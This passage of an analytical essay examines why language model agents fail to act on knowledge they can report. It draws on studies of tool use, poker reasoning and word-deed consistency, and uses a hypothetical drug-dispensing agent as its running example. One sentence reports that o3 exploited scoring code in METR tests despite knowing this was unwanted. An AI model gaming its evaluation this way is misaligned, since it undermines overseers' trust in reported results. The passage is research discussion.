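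The factual questions can also omit what the decision depends on, such as which step comes next. JEV, one of the fast commercial systems, could correctly report where things were in the simulated household. Telling it the next step raised its accuracy by 16 points, while giving it extra facts added about 5. When Li and colleagues asked JEV for the next step, it was right only 67% of the time.

To rule this out, they wrote 1,200 situations with explicit rules, in which the facts they asked JEV about fully determined the right action. JEV answered almost all the factual questions correctly, and always chose the right action when given only a list of the facts. Given the full record of events, it chose correctly only 79% of the time. Adding its own earlier answers to the record raised this to 97%, which clearly shows that JEV had failed to use facts it could report.

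Other systems in the same test had no such problem. Gemma-4-31B chose correctly 99% of the time from the full record. GPT-6.1 chose correctly 93% of the time, but only 26 of its 86 errors came after it had answered the questions about all the relevant facts correctly. Adding GPT-6.1's own answers to the record barely helped, because those answers contained the same misreadings.

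## When knowledge and behaviour come apart, did the system know?

Suppose the dispensing agent correctly answers that patients with failing kidneys must not have a certain drug, and that this patient has failing kidneys, but then releases the drug to her. It may have known that the drug was dangerous but lacked the aim of protecting her. It may have had both the knowledge and the aim but been unable to carry out its decision. Its information may have been available for answering questions but not for choosing actions. Or it may have been skilled only at answering questions, with no underlying information that could have guided its choice to release the drug.

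These four explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | What we should then find |
|---|---|
| It knew but lacked the aim | It uses the same fact skilfully when the fact serves an aim it does have. Reminding it of the fact changes nothing, but changing its incentives does. |
| It knew but could not execute | It states the right decision and the action still goes wrong. Simpler controls help. |
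| Its information was available only for answering | Asking it about the kidneys just before the release corrects the action, without new facts or new incentives. |
| It had only a question-answering skill | Its answers fail when the same facts matter outside a question. Altering whatever produces the answers leaves the releases unchanged. |

An agent can be temporarily unable to use a skill it still has. In Sosa's terms, its instructions can put it in bad shape while it keeps the skill (the seat).

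A missing aim best fits METR's tests of o3, which exploited the scoring code even though it could report that this was unwanted. JEV, the fast system, chose better once researchers added its own earlier answers to the record, so it seems more likely that it had the information but couldn't act on it. But that result doesn't rule out that JEV had only a skill at answering questions, because the answers were by then part of its input and it could have used them as it would use a note from someone else.

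### Divided and in-between belief

Philosophers developed the idea of divided information to describe people. Andy Egan (2008) and, later, Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo defend versions of fragmentation, the view that a person's beliefs form separate bodies of information that guide her in different circumstances. A pharmacist may tell every new colleague that the insulin has moved to the second fridge, yet still walk to the first one when she is busy. She hasn't forgotten the move and needs no new evidence of it. For Elga and Rayo, a full description of her state would specify which information is available to her for which task.

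Eric Schwitzgebel's notion of in-between belief offers an alternative to fragmentation. On his view, to believe something is to be disposed to speak, act and react as a believer typically would. The pharmacist has some of these dispositions and lacks others, so it may be neither quite true nor quite false that she believes the insulin is in the second fridge. If this is right, then once we know how the dispensing agent would answer and act in every situation, there may be no further fact about whether it believed that the drug was dangerous. Fragmentation is the riskier hypothesis because it implies that the agent has stored information that something could make it use when deciding on the release. That also makes the hypothesis more useful to engineers, who can look for what would make the agent use that information.

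### Broersen's argument

In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, Broersen (2025) argues that chatbots' behaviour in conversation is never based on what they know. He says they have knowledge only in the loose sense that a book does. He counts behaviour as based on knowledge only if the behaviour would most likely have been different had the knowledge been different. Older AI programs that chose their actions by consulting stored facts met this condition by design.

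His main example is a chatbot that recites the rules of chess perfectly and then, in the middle of a decent game, makes an illegal move. His argument runs as follows:

1. Training rewards a model for predicting the next piece of text, whatever the text says.
2. A model could therefore learn from books that state the rules of chess wrongly but record only legal games.
3. It would then recite the wrong rules and imitate the legal games, and nothing would alert it to the conflict.
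4. So its statements about the rules would not control its play.
5. Ordinary models learn by the same method, so their statements don't control their play either. The two usually agree because the people who wrote the texts knew the rules and followed them.

On this view, more training makes words and behaviour agree more often, but never makes one the cause of the other.

Broersen thinks the problem is most visible in ethics. He regards ethical conversation as a more abstract pattern than grammar or logic, and so harder to learn, while a model can easily learn to state moral principles from the many texts that discuss them. He also thinks the usual remedies fail. Developers who filter the training texts have to choose between removing offensive texts and removing texts that recommend bad conduct, and even removing both only hides the disconnect between the model's moral statements and its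 conduct. When human raters penalise an offensive answer, they don't give the model the principle behind the penalty, so it learns its conduct from the raters and its moral statements from books. Instructions to behave considerately work only as far as the model has already learned to obey instructions.

People also act against what they know. Broersen replies that a person shown such a contradiction will give reasons or excuses, then change either her conduct or her view. A chatbot apologises because it was trained to, and often repeats the mistake.

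The argument is weak where it moves from the imagined model to ordinary models. A teacher could give a pharmacy student false rules in one course and drill her in correct practice in another. If she never compared them, the rules wouldn't influence her practice, but it wouldn't follow that the rules other pharmacists learn don't influence theirs. In ordinary texts, the rules of chess also help to predict moves, especially in positions that no recorded game contains, so training to predict could favour a network that uses the rules.

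Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that training a model only on prediction doesn't show that it fails to track the truth. Natural selection rewarded reproduction, yet people came to track the truth in some domains. Similarly, the small Othello model was trained only on prediction but came to use a representation of the board.

Broersen also concedes in a footnote that when developers put instructions in a prompt, the model's behaviour depends on knowledge stated in words. But a model's own earlier words enter its input in the same way. If the dispensing agent writes out the rule about kidneys before it decides, the rule can influence the decision just as an instruction can. So it is too strong to say that stated knowledge is never the basis of behaviour. It is still defensible to say that a model may fail to act on something it could have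 stated but didn't, and the hypothesis of divided information also predicts this.

### Can training connect words and deeds?

*Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares models' words with their deeds using 1,225 pairs of questions. One question in a pair might ask whether children should learn to compete or to cooperate, and the other which activity the model would plan as a counsellor at a summer camp. Guessing would produce agreement half the time. GPT-4-Turbo's answers agreed in 76% of pairs, and those of the small Llama-2-7B-Chat in 49%. However, the "deeds" are also answers to multiple-choice questions, so the test compares general answers with answers about particular situations.

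Some of the disagreement probably came from having no firm view. Before it was trained to follow instructions, the small model Mistral-7B gave almost the same probabilities to the options in both questions, with a similarity of 0.97 out of 1, yet its answers agreed only 63% of the time. Xu and colleagues take this to show that such models lack strong beliefs. After that training, its answers agreed slightly more often (66%), but the similarity fell to 0.73. The trained version is a better candidate for divided belief because it favoured one option more clearly in each question, and the favoured options often conflicted.

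Xu and colleagues then trained small models to reverse their answers to one kind of question and checked whether their answers to the other kind changed. The untrained answers changed much less often, and a substantial share of them moved in the wrong direction. Broersen would expect this. Training on matched pairs worked better, raising Mistral-7B-Instruct's agreement to 86%, compared with 71% after training that only repeated the original questions. Broersen would expect this too, because matched examples teach both halves of the pair and can make them agree without connecting them, so higher agreement can't settle the dispute. Training only a model's words would have to reliably change its deeds to count against his view, and it did not in these models, which date from 2023 and 2024.

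There is some evidence of transfer from a different kind of training. *PaperGuide* (2026) describes a small agent trained to read research papers, and tests it on a version of the bandit game, where Schmied and colleagues' results had suggested that training can narrow the gap. When its reasoning was correct, the agent chose the right button 50.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model of the same size. But choosing at random among the three buttons would have succeeded a third of the time, and the agent reasoned correctly at only 16.5% of steps.

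Reasoning before acting seems to matter more. On tasks that always require a tool, *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) takes the share of cases where a model judges correctly but acts wrongly, and subtracts the share where it judges wrongly but acts correctly. The result was 42.6 percentage points for a large Qwen3 model and 2.0 for the version that reasons first. A difference near zero is possible even with many mismatches, because the two kinds cancel out. Still, such a large drop is much easier to explain if reasoning lets the model use its information when it acts than if the model has only an answering skill.

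### Looking inside the system

We can find out whether someone thinks rain is more likely than snow by offering her a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money. (Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that hypothetical bets are more informative than this implies.) But researchers can read and alter every number in a network, which they can't do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning a mechanism that marks a claim as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and uses the mark to determine the model's output.

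They set four conditions for calling a representation belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Applied to a representation of whether a drug is safe, they come roughly to this:

- **Accuracy:** it is usually right about which drugs are safe.
- **Coherence:** it fits with the agent's representations of related claims, so that it doesn't mark a drug as both safe and unsafe.
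- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way for antibiotics and heart drugs.
- **Use:** it affects what the agent outputs.

A probe can help with the first three, but it can't show that the system uses the representation. To test that, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the system's behaviour changes.

Suppose researchers change the agent's representation of the patient's kidneys from "failing" to "normal" in the middle of a run. If both the agent's answer and its decision to release the drug change, the same information guides both, and a wrong release is more likely to come from the agent's aims. If only the answer changes, the information was not available for that release, but it would be worth testing other settings. If the change affects releases in some of them without the agent first writing the answer down, the agent has more than an answering skill. These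 experiments need care because a large enough change can disrupt the network in ways unrelated to kidneys.

Even a complete map of what an agent represents as true would leave out its aims. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers need to identify propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be so. Finding active concepts is not enough, since "kill" and "humans" could belong to either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Finding the proposition is not enough either, because a system may represent an earthquake as having happened or as something to bring about. Chalmers' long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. To avoid the dispute over whether machines have minds, he allows for generalised attitudes that even a thermostat could have, by representing one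 temperature and aiming at another.

Chalmers also distinguishes dispositional attitudes from occurrent ones. Dispositional attitudes are usually inactive, and a network would store them in its weights. Occurrent attitudes are active at a given time and would appear in its activations. The dispensing agent could have the rule about kidneys in its weights without activating it at the moment of release. That would be a mechanical version of Aristotle's distinction between having knowledge and using it, and a log of the agent's activations might show when the agent had the rule but didn't use it.

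Early results suggest that such a log would not explain everything. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents moving through simple grid worlds described in text. The agents often represented their situation and the value of their options more reliably than their behaviour reflected. Their preferences sharpened and their reported uncertainty fell around a point of commitment, but particular changes in belief did not consistently explain changes in which action they preferred.

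### Recognising the need for a tool

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, used probes to find where such failures arise. They gave four small models 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator available, and 817 factual questions with a search tool. Whether a model needs a tool depends on how well it does without one, so they first had each model attempt every problem ten times without tools. If a model failed a problem even once, they counted the tool as necessary for that model and problem.

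| Model, on arithmetic | Needed the calculator but did not call it | Called it without needing it | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% |

On the factual questions, the total mismatch ranged from 30.8% to 41.8%. These totals combine errors of very different importance. Using a calculator unnecessarily, for example, does little harm. The classification also depends partly on chance, because a model that solves a problem 95% of the time will still fail at least once in ten attempts about 40% of the time.

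Cheng and colleagues then trained one probe to detect from a model's activations whether the model needed the tool, and another to detect whether it was about to call the tool. Both worked reasonably well on arithmetic, but the probe for need worked less well on factual questions. In the two models whose errors they traced, most errors were cases where the probe correctly detected whether the model needed the tool, but the model called it unnecessarily or failed to call it when needed. This happened even when the probe was very confident. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models usually recognise whether they need a tool but fail to act on this.

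That conclusion assumes that the model has recognised whatever the probe detects. The researchers trained the probe on the models' actual success rates, and they note that the difficulty of an arithmetic problem is visible on its surface. The probe may therefore have detected that a sum was long, rather than a judgement by the model that it needed help. A better probe would detect need correctly in more cases, so some failures of recognition would be reclassified as failures of action even though the model had not changed.

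Asking the models gives nearly the opposite diagnosis. When Cheng and colleagues asked them whether a tool was necessary, yes or no, the answers matched actual need poorly. No model scored above 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" for every factual question. But the models mostly acted on their answers. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B went against its answer only 2% of the time, and the worst model did so 20% of the time. By this test, the models often failed to recognise when they needed a tool and then acted consistently with that mistake. Asking also changed what they did, on 49% of the arithmetic problems for Qwen3-8B, so the answers may not reflect how the models decide when nobody asks.

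Interventions could help decide between these diagnoses, but the ones Cheng and colleagues tried leave the main question open. On arithmetic problems, pushing the activations along the direction that predicts a tool call almost always produced or suppressed a call, which confirms that this direction affects whether the model calls a tool. They did not push along the direction that predicts whether a tool is needed because, they argued, no output faithfully shows what a model has recognised. But they could have checked whether doing so made tool calls more frequent. If it had, the models would have been using the signal to some extent.

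The researchers also had software force or block a tool call according to the probe for whether a tool was needed. This cut Qwen3-8B's mismatch on new arithmetic problems from 41.6% to 9.4%. The information was therefore good enough to guide action, but the added software used it rather than the model.

### Knowing the premises without the conclusion

In Cheng and colleagues' main experiment, the models never had to write down a decision before acting. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, required agents playing Texas Hold'em poker to do so. The written decision makes it possible to tell whether an agent failed to draw the right conclusion from its reasoning, or drew a conclusion and then did something else.

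The second failure was very rare. Agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Pro acted against their stated decision in 0.3%, 1.8% and 0.0% of cases, respectively. When Wang instead used a program to guess the decision from the wording of their reasoning, the rates appeared to be 22 to 33%. The agents mention several options before settling on one, and the program often picked the wrong one. Other reports of models acting against their own reasoning could contain the same error.

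The failures came earlier. Wang had Haiku write down its estimated chance of winning, the share of the pot it would have to pay to stay in, a rule for comparing them, and its decision. The rule was to raise if the chance of winning exceeded that share by more than 0.05. In one hand, Haiku estimated a chance of 0.42 and a share of 0.25, and correctly calculated that the threshold for raising was 0.30. It then wrote that 0.42 was "not significantly above" 0.30 and called instead of raising. Of the errors Wang could interpret, 65% were of this kind, and nearly all of those were too cautious.

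Haiku may have known less than this suggests. The prompt included the rule and an instruction to write it out, so Haiku only had to copy the rule to state it correctly. The rule is also a crude guide to poker, and Haiku's caution may reflect other things it had learned about the game. Wang argues that ignorance of the rule was not the problem, because agents did no better when a different prompt included a rule. But the rule in that prompt was to "call or raise" with a good hand, while the scoring usually required a raise, so an agent could follow the prompt and still lose marks.

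The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Wang's agents nearly always carried out a decision once they had written it down, and Cheng and colleagues' models usually did. When a model calls no tool despite an internal sign that it needs one, it may never have concluded that it should call one. In that case the failure would come before the decision, as it did in Wang's study. Some of Gemma's failures in the bandit game may also have come before a decision, since Schmied and colleagues judged its reasoning by the scores it had calculated, not by whether it then named the right button.

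So an inability to execute explains few of the failures in these two studies, and "knowing-doing gap" is a misleading name for many of them. If the dispensing agent writes down the rule and the kidney result but concludes that the drug is safe, it may have known two facts that implied the danger, but it did not know that the drug was dangerous for this patient. If it writes "refer" and the drug still goes to the ward, the hospital should check the software that carries out the agent's decisions before asking what the agent knew.
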